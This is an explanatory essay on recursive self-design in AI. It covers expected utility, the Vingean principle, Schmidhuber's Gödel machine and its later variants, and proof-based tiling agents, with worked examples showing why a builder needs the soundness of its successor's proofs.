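# Building an AI that builds an expected utility maximizer: why recursive self-design calls for proofs about proofs

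## Expected utility, successors and formal proof

Recursive self-design happens when an AI system (the builder) designs another AI system (the successor), which may in turn design a third. Researchers in this area study what the builder should establish about the successor before switching it on. The field is small and draws on decision theory and mathematical logic. Much of its early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like the repeating tiles of a floor. The builder needs a standard for deciding which successors are worth building, and the usual one is expected utility.

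Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the result of a choice is uncertain. Each possible outcome o has a utility U(o), a number that is higher the more the chooser prefers that outcome. Write P_A(o) for the probability of the outcome o given the act A. The expected utility of the act is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o.

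An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, an outcome worth 5. Without it, the walker ends up either wet (worth 0) or dry with free hands (worth 10).

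| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

So the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, with dry and free at the top and wet at the bottom. But taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to reflect how much better one outcome is than another, and a designer who gives a machine the right ranking with the wrong distances has given it the wrong goal. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which choice is best.

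Decision theorists disagree about what "given the act" means. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, so an act can be evidence about things it does not cause, while causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The dispute makes no difference to the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one neither causes rain nor indicates it.

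### Building something that will choose

Suppose the walker can also build a small device that stands by the door and hands over the umbrella only if it detects rain. The walker then gets 5 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Ignoring the cost of building the device, the expected utility of building it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, which is better than either of the original acts. The gain arises because the device chooses later than its builder, using information the builder did not have.

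Formally, building the device is one more act with its own expected utility. To calculate the 7, the walker had to write down what the device would do in rain and in dry weather, then add up the results. Deciding whether to take an umbrella requires only a forecast of the weather, but deciding whether to build the device also requires a forecast of everything it will do in response. With two kinds of weather and two possible choices, the list of responses is short, but nobody could write it down for a successor that has to run a company or a laboratory.

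A program that rewrites its own code is in the same position as a builder, because it has to decide whether running the new version would be better than carrying on as it is. The only difference is that the successor replaces the builder, so once the new code is running, the old code can no longer catch a mistake. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and mathematics, extends the idea to an agent deciding whether to think for another minute. A chess program with a model of itself would not think for the extra minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing the game, and it has to judge this without knowing what those thoughts will be.

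How much the builder's judgement matters depends on what it is building. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification techniques could plausibly show that the drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has to run a whole war, with far more freedom to invent strategies that its designers never considered. Soares and Fallenstein think people will probably specify a generally intelligent system that creates or becomes a superintelligent one, rather than specify the superintelligent one directly. The final system's reliability would then depend on how well the first one reasoned about what it was making.

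### Judging a successor without foreseeing its moves

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a builder can't use backwards induction to forecast everything a smarter successor will do. This method would extend the umbrella calculation by starting from the last decision the successor could face, working out what it would choose there, and then going back one decision at a time until the forecast was complete. They reason that a builder able to do this for every scenario would already know all of its successor's actions, so the successor would not be any smarter than the builder. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had run into the problem in his own work. In a remark that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces, Vinge describes how extrapolation breaks down for any writer who tries to imagine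 intelligences greater than our own.

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So a programmer who wants to write a program that plays better than any human has to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. Yet as the program gets stronger, the programmer can be more confident that it will win, even while becoming less able to predict how.

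A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could in theory carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, and so predict every move. That is correct, but the principle is about limited time and effort, not about whether the moves are knowable. The limit matters to a builder because working out what the successor would do in every situation that might arise would mean doing all the successor's work in advance, plus a great deal of work for situations that never come up. The builder would then gain very little by building the successor.

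Before the match, Deep Blue's programmers knew how the program searched through the tree of possible moves and replies, and from this they could conclude that it was selecting moves that tend towards winning. Reasoning of this kind, about a mind whose particular outputs the reasoner cannot predict, is called Vingean reflection.

An agent's action criterion is the rule it checks before it acts. For example, a chess program might play a move only after finding a proof that the move forces checkmate. Its builder cannot name in advance any move the program will play, but can still reason that the program will have proved that whatever move it plays forces checkmate, so the move does force checkmate. Arbital expresses this as a rule that a builder's reasoning may refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every action" or "there is some action", and never by name.

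The checkmate argument has a gap. The builder concludes that the move forces mate because the program has proved that it does, but this follows only if what the program proves is true. The builder cannot check the proof in advance, because the program will not find it until the game is under way. The builder therefore needs a general reason to believe whatever the program will prove.

### Why the theory works with proofs

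Standard expected utility theory has no room for Vingean reflection, as Fallenstein and Soares say in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Part of the reason is that ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who knows how a machine is built also knows what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the assumption with a closed box that contains an elaborate contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. A person could know every part of the contraption and still be unable to say which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out is too hard. Standard probability theory cannot represent that person's uncertainty. It likewise assumes that a builder with its successor's source code knows every action the code will ever produce, so the question of how to judge a successor without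 foreseeing its actions cannot come up.

A reasoner that works by formal proof is better suited to this problem because, at any moment, it has proved some things and not others, and it can prove a general statement about all of its successor's actions without having worked out any one of them. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real systems would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They defend using proof because it appears to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning available, and because work on it may carry over to more realistic systems. Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda adds that people who want extremely high reliability, in autopilot software for example, already turn to formal logic. A sceptic could accept these reasons for starting with proof and still doubt that much will carry over.

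*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to builders that maximize expected utility and sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a self-modifying program should attach a proof to every modification, and suggests that progress in software verification and large language models makes this worth revisiting. The best-known early design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite helps.

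### Theories, proofs and proof checkers

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, it must always be possible to decide mechanically whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A program called a proof checker can therefore determine whether any list of formulas is a valid proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity or centuries of work, but checking one is mechanical, and a checker can be short and simple even when the proofs it reads are very long.

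The standard example of a theory is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, which is about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero and a mark for "the next number", so 1 is written 0′ and 2 is written 0″. A few of its axioms govern this mark (zero is not the next number after anything, and different numbers have different next numbers). Others give the rules of addition and multiplication. The rest express induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property the language can express, but they all have the same form and a program can easily recognise them.

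Here is a proof in PA that 1 + 1 = 2, complete except for some routine logic. One axiom is x + y′ = (x + y)′. Putting 0′ for x and 0 for y gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. Another axiom is x + 0 = x, so the right-hand side is 0″. This gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″, which is 1 + 1 = 2 in everyday notation. Logicians write PA ⊢ 1 + 1 = 2 to mean that PA has a proof of the sentence.

Consistency and soundness matter to anyone who relies on a theory's proofs. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a machine that acted on its proofs could find one in favour of any action. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. For example, suppose a theory has the axioms for zero, next numbers, addition and multiplication, but not induction,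 and also has the false axiom "some number is equal to the next number after it". This theory is consistent, because without induction the other axioms cannot exclude an extra object, beyond all the ordinary numbers, that is its own next number. Consistency is therefore not enough for the builder of the chess program, since a consistent theory could still prove that a losing move forces mate.

### Three different things to prove

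PA is about numbers, so the builder's question about proofs has to be expressed in numbers. Kurt Gödel's coding method makes this possible by assigning a number to each symbol, then to each formula, and then to each proof. The assignment must be purely mechanical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*. A common method uses prime numbers. The *Godels Incompleteness Theorems Worksheet*, a set of university exercises, codes a sentence stating that every number has a next number. The sentence has ten symbols, whose numbers are 10, 17, 9, 13, 7, 13, 4, 6, 17 and 8. Its code is the product of the first ten primes, each raised to the matching symbol's number, or 2¹⁰ × 3¹⁷ × 5⁹ and so on up to 29⁸. Factoring this 98-digit product gives the sentence back symbol by symbol, because a number has only one factorisation into primes.

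A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method gives each proof a single number. The statement "this list is a valid proof of that sentence" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which a program can test and PA can express. PA can therefore also express "there is a number that codes a proof of φ", where φ is any sentence of arithmetic. This is usually written □φ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* reads as "φ is provable in T", for a sufficiently strong theory T such as PA. Although □φ is about proofs, it is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, so we can ask whether PA proves it.

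Let φ be the sentence 1 + 1 = 2. Proving φ means carrying out the short derivation above, which is about addition.

To prove □φ is to prove that such a derivation exists. The straightforward way is to take the derivation's code number and verify, by a long mechanical calculation inside PA, that it passes the test for being a proof of φ. So whenever PA proves a sentence, PA can also prove that the sentence is provable. The converse can fail in principle, because a theory could prove that a proof of φ exists when there is none. Logicians often rule this out by assuming that the theories they study are sound for sentences of the simple form "there is a number such that...".

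The sentence "if □φ, then φ" states only that φ is true if it is provable. It does not assert that φ is true or that φ is provable. When φ is 1 + 1 = 2, the conditional is trivial to prove because PA already proves φ.

If we replace the 2 with a 3, the conditional is no longer trivial. PA proves that 1 + 1 is not 3, so "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3" holds only if 1 + 1 = 3 is not provable, which is true exactly when PA is consistent.

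The collection of these conditionals, one for each sentence φ, is the soundness schema. A builder that has proved the conditional for "this move forces mate" can accept the move as soon as it learns that a proof exists, without reading the proof. The checkmate argument lacked this step. An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong likewise describes trust between such agents as the ability to prove that whatever a later agent concludes will be true. The builder does not know which move will come up, so it needs the conditional for every move that the successor might consider. However, Gödel's results limit which of these conditionals it can prove about a theory as strong as its own.

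## The Gödel machine: rewriting code after a proof that it helps

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The rewritten program replaces the original, so the machine builds its own successor. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the design in *Gödel Machines*. He named it after Kurt Gödel because the program contains a description of itself and proves theorems about that description, much as Gödel constructed sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves.

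The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which reads inputs from the outside world and sends outputs back. It can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. Both run on the same hardware, so searching leaves less time for solving, and the machine has to account for this when it compares its options. A rewrite could improve the solver alone, change how the two programs divide the computer's time, or delete them both.

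### What the machine reasons from

The machine's life consists of numbered time steps, or cycles, from 1 to T, and T may be unknown. The state s(t) is the content of the machine's memory at cycle t, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Env(t) is the state of the environment at the same cycle, and r(t) is a number that the machine receives as its reward. Schmidhuber's usual choice of utility is the expected sum of all the rewards still to come:

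u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here "time" is the current cycle, and the bar means "given". E_μ is a probability-weighted average, as in the umbrella example, and μ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. If nobody knows μ, the designer can specify a set of candidate distributions instead. The designer can also choose a different utility, such as the worst-case reward, provided it can be written formally.

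The searcher's proofs use a theory that Schmidhuber calls A. It has to include much more than arithmetic, because its axioms describe both the machine and its surroundings.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the memory | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Reward | The cost of operations and outputs, and the value of certain inputs | The total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
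| Environment | How inputs can depend on earlier outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and strings | Standard mathematics for reasoning about future states | The rules of probability |
| Initial state | The memory at cycle 1, including the initial program | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The quantity to maximize | The formula above |

The initial program therefore contains axioms that describe itself. Schmidhuber argues that a finite program can hold a full description of itself, even though the description must also cover the description, because some programs can print their own complete code.

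### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher does not write out proofs line by line. It runs short programs called proof techniques, which generate proofs as they go. A proof technique can read any part of the memory, but it can change the current proof or trigger a rewrite only through six special instructions:

- get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n and adds the result. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops.
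- delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free memory.
- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the memory and adds their contents as a theorem.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies a stretch of working memory into a slot called switchprog, which holds the candidate replacement program.
- check() tests whether the last theorem in the proof justifies running switchprog.

The machine can extend a proof only with these instructions, so no invalid step can get in and the machine needs no separate proof checker. A rewrite could replace these instructions too, a possibility that led to a debate in 2004.

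The state2theorem instruction has no counterpart in ordinary logic, because it lets the machine accept an observation as a theorem. For example, if a technique calls it at cycle 7,770,000, the new theorem might be that bits 6 to 9 read 1001 at cycle 7,775,555, because the reading took the cycles in between. This is how information from the environment gets into proofs. The instruction also helps when the quickest way to find out what a program will output is to run it. Some parts of the memory, such as the pointer to the instruction that does the reading, change while the machine is reading them, so state2theorem first checks that the bits won't change during the reading and does nothing if they will.

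The aim of all this is to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

Here t₁ is a particular cycle in the near future. The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 hands control to switchprog. The sign ⊕ means "with this bit replaced", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') is the machine's memory at t₁ with the switchbit set to 1. The left side is the expected utility from t₁ onwards if the machine switches. The right side is the expected utility if it keeps running its current program and looking for other rewrites. The ⊕ notation lets a proof compare these two options even if the laws of the hardware already determine which one will happen.

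The target theorem specifies a cycle, t₁, because proving and checking take time, and a rewrite that would help now might not help later. When a technique calls check(), the instruction first compares the last theorem with the form above. If it matches, check() tests whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before t₁. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog, which can overwrite everything except a few parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

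### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if A is consistent, running a switchprog that has passed the test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This justifies taking the first rewrite that beats the current program, even though the searcher might have been about to find a better one. At t₁ the machine can either switch or carry on, and carrying on includes finding and running any later rewrites. The right side of the target theorem already includes the value of those later rewrites, so a rewrite with higher utility than the right side is better than waiting.

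To illustrate the comparison, suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and its solver gains 1 unit of utility per cycle. The searcher has a candidate program that gains 2 per cycle but has no proof searcher of its own. If the machine waits, the best program its search will find gains 3 per cycle.

| Situation | Switch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The better program is 100 cycles away | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 |
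| The better program is 800 cycles away | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 800 × 1 + 200 × 3 = 1,400 |
| The better program is 100 cycles away, and the candidate keeps the searcher | 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900 | 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 |

If the candidate would end the search, the machine should wait when the better program is 100 cycles away. When the better program is 800 cycles away, the machine should switch, even though it will then never get the program that earns 3. So "optimal" means that waiting would have been worse, given the utility function, axioms, hardware and search speed the machine started with. The machine may still not end up with the best possible program.

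The utilities cover the rest of the machine's life, so they include the effects of any later rewrites the new program makes. If the first rewrite would lead to a disastrous second one, the expected disaster lowers the left side of the target theorem. The machine can change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which permits any rewrite that provably does not make things worse.

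The theorem assumes only that A is consistent, which is too weak for the same reason as in the chess example. Suppose the environment axioms wrongly state that pulling a certain lever gives a large reward, and the machine has never pulled it. The machine could then prove a target theorem and rewrite itself to keep pulling the lever for as long as it runs, even though the lever does nothing. The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true of the machine and its surroundings, or at least accurate enough that the target theorems they prove are correct. Schmidhuber notes that when a prediction made with probability below 1 fails, the failure need not contradict the axioms, but the probabilities can still be wrong.

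### How long the first search could take

The simplest way to search would be to generate every proof in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with proof length. Schmidhuber's initial searcher instead goes through proof techniques, which are programs that print proofs, because a short program can print a very long proof. It gives shorter techniques higher probabilities. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique w made of l instructions gets the probability P(w) = K⁻ˡ.

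The search then proceeds in phases numbered from 1. In phase i, the searcher runs each technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, then undoes its effects. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. More probable techniques get more time, but every technique with a positive probability eventually gets some.

Schmidhuber proves that this method has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique w can prove a theorem of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs O(f(k)) steps, meaning at most a constant times f(k). The constant is proportional to 1/P(w) and does not depend on k. The search is therefore optimal in how its running time grows as problems get harder, but this result is little help in predicting how long a particular search will take.

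For example, with 16 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has probability 16⁻²⁰, so 1/P(w) is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take about 38 million years, and this figure must still be multiplied by the number of steps the technique itself needs.

Schmidhuber knew about this problem and used it to argue for his design. The searcher adapts Leonid Levin's universal search, which he says has constant slowdowns that are typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, he gives the same figure for two systems by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, which also search for proofs but can never change the code that does the searching. A Gödel machine can in principle rewrite its searcher to remove the delay, although the limits on what a theory can prove about its own proofs make such a rewrite hard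 to justify. Even if the rewrite is possible, the machine has to find it using the slow searcher. Schmidhuber also describes a way to reuse successful techniques, but it can speed up only the searches that come after the first success.

### A case where the proof is easy

Schmidhuber gives an example in which the first rewrite should be easy to find. The initial solver is Hutter's AIXI(t,l), which goes through a very long set-up phase before it acts. The environment contains a lever, and the machine gets the most reward by pressing it repeatedly.

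Suppose a million cycles remain at t₁. Each lever press takes one cycle and gives a reward of 1, and the axioms state that no cycle can give more. The candidate program only presses the lever, and switching to it takes 10 cycles, so the left side of the target theorem is 999,990. If the machine does not switch, it gets no reward during the set-up phase, which has thousands of cycles left. It could leave this phase early by finding another rewrite, but suppose the hardware axioms imply that finding and checking another proof would take at least 100 cycles. Then the right side is at most 999,900, and the target theorem follows.

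The proof doesn't have to cover later rewrites individually, because the ceiling of 1 per cycle applies to all of them. It requires only an upper bound on the right side, not the exact value. After the switch, the machine has no proof searcher and presses the lever for the rest of its lifetime.

### Would the machine ever find a first rewrite?

In the LessWrong discussion *AI reflection problem*, a commenter accepted that the search would succeed in a case like the lever, but asked whether a Gödel machine in a richer environment would ever rewrite its code. The best strategy may be uncomputable, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that a strategy is best. The commenter saw no reason the search would ever end in such cases, and found no convincing answer in Schmidhuber's writings.

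The lever argument fails in a richer environment because the ceiling is too high to be useful. Suppose a cycle can yield up to 100, the current solver yields 1, and the candidate yields 2. The ceiling shows only that waiting yields at most 100 per cycle, which does not prove that switching is better. The machine needs a much tighter limit on what its search might find. To get one, it has to reason about discoveries it has not made yet, which is close to the prediction that the Vingean principle rules out.

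Rewrites that leave the searcher unchanged may avoid this problem. In the last row of the earlier table, both options include 900 cycles at a reward of 3 per cycle. A proof could cancel these terms without specifying the better program or its reward, and switching would then be better by the 100 extra reward earned in the meantime. Schmidhuber likewise expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He imagines a machine-controlled agent at 8 pm with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8:30. It should be able to prove that it has to leave now without working out the best route.

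But the machine would have to prove that the later discoveries cancel out. A better solver acts differently, so the machine receives different inputs, which can change what the searcher later proves. Later rewrites would also have to beat a stronger program. The LessWrong discussion left open whether such proofs exist in realistic environments, and Schmidhuber's theorems do not settle the question because they describe what happens once the machine has found a proof.

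Another participant objected that requiring proof would stop the machine from taking sensible risks. It could not even tentatively adopt RSA, a widely used encryption method, without a proof that RSA is unbreakable. The machine assigns probabilities to states of the environment but not to unproved mathematical statements, so it has the same problem as standard probability theory with the box of ramps.

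Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine can never prove a target theorem. He replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This seems wrong about how people improve software, since programmers often adopt a faster routine after trying it on examples, without any proof that it is better.

The first commenter also suggested a simpler design. A fixed outer program would contain the proof searcher and the utility function, and it would replace only an inner program that acts on the world. The commenter expected this design to keep most of the speed-up, because the outer program could install an inner program that modifies itself. However, the inner program might damage the hardware that runs the outer program. Someone suggested in reply that any solution to this problem would require the outer program to reason about itself after all.

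### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation and described its progress in MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can inspect and change its own source code, its variables and the list of function calls in progress. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer gets about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. Sleight can also run the solver, the searcher and a scheduler that divides time between them. Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved.

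The proof searcher was not finished. Steunebrink was still writing a Sleight program that encodes the rules by which Sleight runs programs, and the searcher needs this description before it can prove anything about its own behaviour. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed to reason about something that doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine reasons about running code that includes the prover. He named Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle. Steunebrink was not very optimistic that anyone could start such a program and simply wait for it to improve itself. He was also working on a different architecture, which he expected people to test and correct as it grew.

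No full implementation has appeared since, and several later systems have kept the name but dropped the proofs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine judges rewrites by benchmark results. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how well all of a program's descendants will perform, because a program that does well itself can have weak successors. This estimate concerns the same long-run effects as the target theorem, but it comes from sampling and testing. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate that a rewrite improves a specified objective, and they acknowledge that this is a weaker guarantee. They argue that formal proofs are difficult to obtain for learning systems evaluated on noisy data.

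*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that a self-improvement scheme for language models can be made equivalent to a Gödel machine and keep its guarantee of global optimality. To be equivalent, the scheme must take a set of axioms and a utility function from outside and replace its own way of evaluating changes. It therefore still depends on finding a proof for each rewrite, a step that Steunebrink's implementation had not reached.

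## Why the builder must reason about its successor's proofs

A Gödel machine has to prove things about its hardware, rewards and running time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model leaves out almost everything except whether the builder can trust its successor. A builder, A1, can construct a successor, A0. Both have the same goal, G, and A0 takes an action only after proving that the action achieves G. The goal is a yes-or-no condition because goals with degrees and probabilities need additional formal tools.

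Suppose that A0 can write to two registers, memory cells that each hold one number. The goal is for the registers to hold two whole numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers alone pays $0, and any other contents cost $1,000.

A0 should not guess, because the penalty for being wrong is large. A guess that is right 95% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$31, which is worse than doing nothing. A guess is worth making only if it is right more than about 98% of the time.

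A0 can prove that writing 2 in the first register and 6 in the second achieves G, because 2 + 6 = 8, 2 × 6 = 12, and a register holds whatever number a program last wrote to it. Writing 6 in the first and 2 in the second would also work. A1 could find both answers itself, but under the Vingean principle its argument for building A0 must not mention 2 or 6 and must work for any action A0 might choose.

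### What A1 learns from A0's design

Suppose A0 consists of a search program, a proof checker and one instruction that writes to the registers. The search program might try pairs of numbers one by one or solve the equation x² − 8x + 12 = 0. Either way, it passes the checker a proposed action and a proof that the action achieves G. The write instruction runs only if the checker accepts the proof, and it can run only once.

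Let does(a) stand for the sentence "A0 takes action a", and let an arrow mean "if … then". As before, □ means that a proof exists, here in A0's theory. Once A1 has built A0, A1 would like to reason as follows:

| Line | Statement | A1's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every action a, does(a) → □(does(a) → G) | A0's code |
| 2 | does(a) | An assumption about some unnamed action a |
| 3 | □(does(a) → G) | Lines 1 and 2 |
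| 4 | does(a) → G | Line 3, if whatever A0 can prove is true |
| 5 | G | Lines 2 and 4 |

A1 derives line 1 by reading A0's code, without running it. It traces every route to the write instruction and finds that each one goes through the checker. It must also prove that the checker accepts only valid proofs. It doesn't have to study how the search program works, because the checker rejects any invalid proof the search produces. But A1 does need to know that the search program can't alter the checker or write to the registers without going through it.

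A1 learns from line 3 that a proof exists, but it has not seen the proof, which might be a billion lines long and which A0 may not find for years. Line 3 is about proofs and line 4 is about what will be in the registers, so to derive line 4 from line 3, A1 needs the conditional "if □(does(a) → G), then does(a) → G". This is one instance of the soundness schema, and A1 needs such an instance for every action open to A0.

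A1 can't skip this step because its successor could be faulty. Suppose A0's axioms wrongly state that the second register adds 1 to any number it receives. A0 can then prove that writing 2 and 5 achieves G. Its checker works perfectly, and lines 1 to 3 are true of it. But the registers end up holding 2 and 5, which add to 7, and the attempt costs $1,000.

A1 could guard against this fault by checking that A0's axioms are identical to its own. A1 would then accept any of A0's proofs that it read. But it would still have to show that everything A0 could ever prove is true, and a consistent theory can't prove this about a theory as strong as itself.

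People move from "this is provable" to "this is true" without noticing. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) first justify a proof-based agent informally, relying on the belief that the theorems of its theory are true. They would like the agent to justify its successor by the same argument. But when they write the argument inside the agent's own theory, they have to state that belief as an explicit assumption, which is the conditional that A1 lacks.

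### Rice's theorem and the choice of design

A1 has no method for sorting all possible successors into safe and unsafe ones, so Line 1 may seem to ask too much of it. This limit follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, take any program p and construct a second program that runs p and, if p finishes, writes 1 and 1 in the registers. Whether the second program does harm depends on whether p finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide that for every p.

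But A1 doesn't need to sort them, because it only has to choose one design. It can choose one that makes line 1 easy to prove, with a single write instruction placed directly behind the checker. Similarly, no program can decide every statement of arithmetic, but we can still prove particular ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2. A1 can decline to build any design it can't understand, though it will then pass over some that would have worked.

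Reading code is also a more reliable guide to behaviour than most kinds of prediction. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the model, Yudkowsky argues that self-modification will at first happen inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment. He concedes that the model's first-order logic is a poor fit for most other environments.

### When A0 finds no proof

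The five lines cover only the case in which A0 acts. If A0's search fails, it leaves the registers alone and G is false. So even if A1 could justify line 4, it could not prove that building A0 achieves G. If A1, like A0, acts only when it can prove that an action achieves G, it will never build A0.

A1 could respond by proving that A0's search will succeed. This is easy with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, because a program that tries every pair of small numbers must eventually reach 2 and 6. But A1 can prove this only because it has already solved the problem. If the required product were 13, no pair of whole numbers would work and A0's search would fail. With a hard enough problem, A1 can't tell in advance whether a solution exists.

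A1 therefore needs a weaker action criterion. Let D be the default outcome, in which the registers keep their original contents. A1 now only has to prove that building A0 leads to D or G. If A0 acts, G follows from lines 1 to 5. If A0 never acts, the result is D, because only A0's write instruction can change the registers. A1 can't determine which will happen, but if line 4 holds, the payoff will be $0 or $20, not −$1,000.

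A0 can also use the weaker criterion and act whenever it has proved that the action leads to D or G. This still allows every action the stronger criterion allowed, since any proof of G is also a proof of "D or G". It also lets A0, too, build a successor whose success it can't guarantee.

The weaker criterion also allows A1 to build a useless successor. If A0's search program never proposes anything, the registers stay as they are and the payoff is always $0. The criterion prevents the penalty, but earning the $20 depends on how good the search is.

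Fallenstein and Soares deliberately separate finding a good action from guarding against a harmful one. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester, which looks for something better. The suggester must supply a proof that its proposal has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had described the aim as an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". In this design, the suggester is responsible for the benefit, while the fallback and the proof check prevent the destruction.

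With the registers, "at least as good as the fallback" means a payoff of at least $0, which is the same condition as D or G. Comparing payoffs doesn't get rid of the gap, though. To approve a successor of the same kind, the agent tries to prove two inequalities:

new agent ≥ new fallback ≥ old fallback

Both fallbacks leave the registers alone, so each is worth $0 and the right-hand inequality holds. For the left-hand inequality, the agent reads the successor's code and finds that the successor always takes either its fallback action, which makes the two sides equal, or an action it has proved to be at least as good. In the second case, the old agent again has to infer that the action is at least as good from the fact that this is provable.

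Leaving the registers alone is a convenient default because it is worth $0 whatever A0 can prove. The Gödel machine's default is to keep running as a Gödel machine, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that this makes its target theorem very hard to prove. The machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than this default. But if its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a "proof" in favour of any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't prove that any rewrite beats the default.

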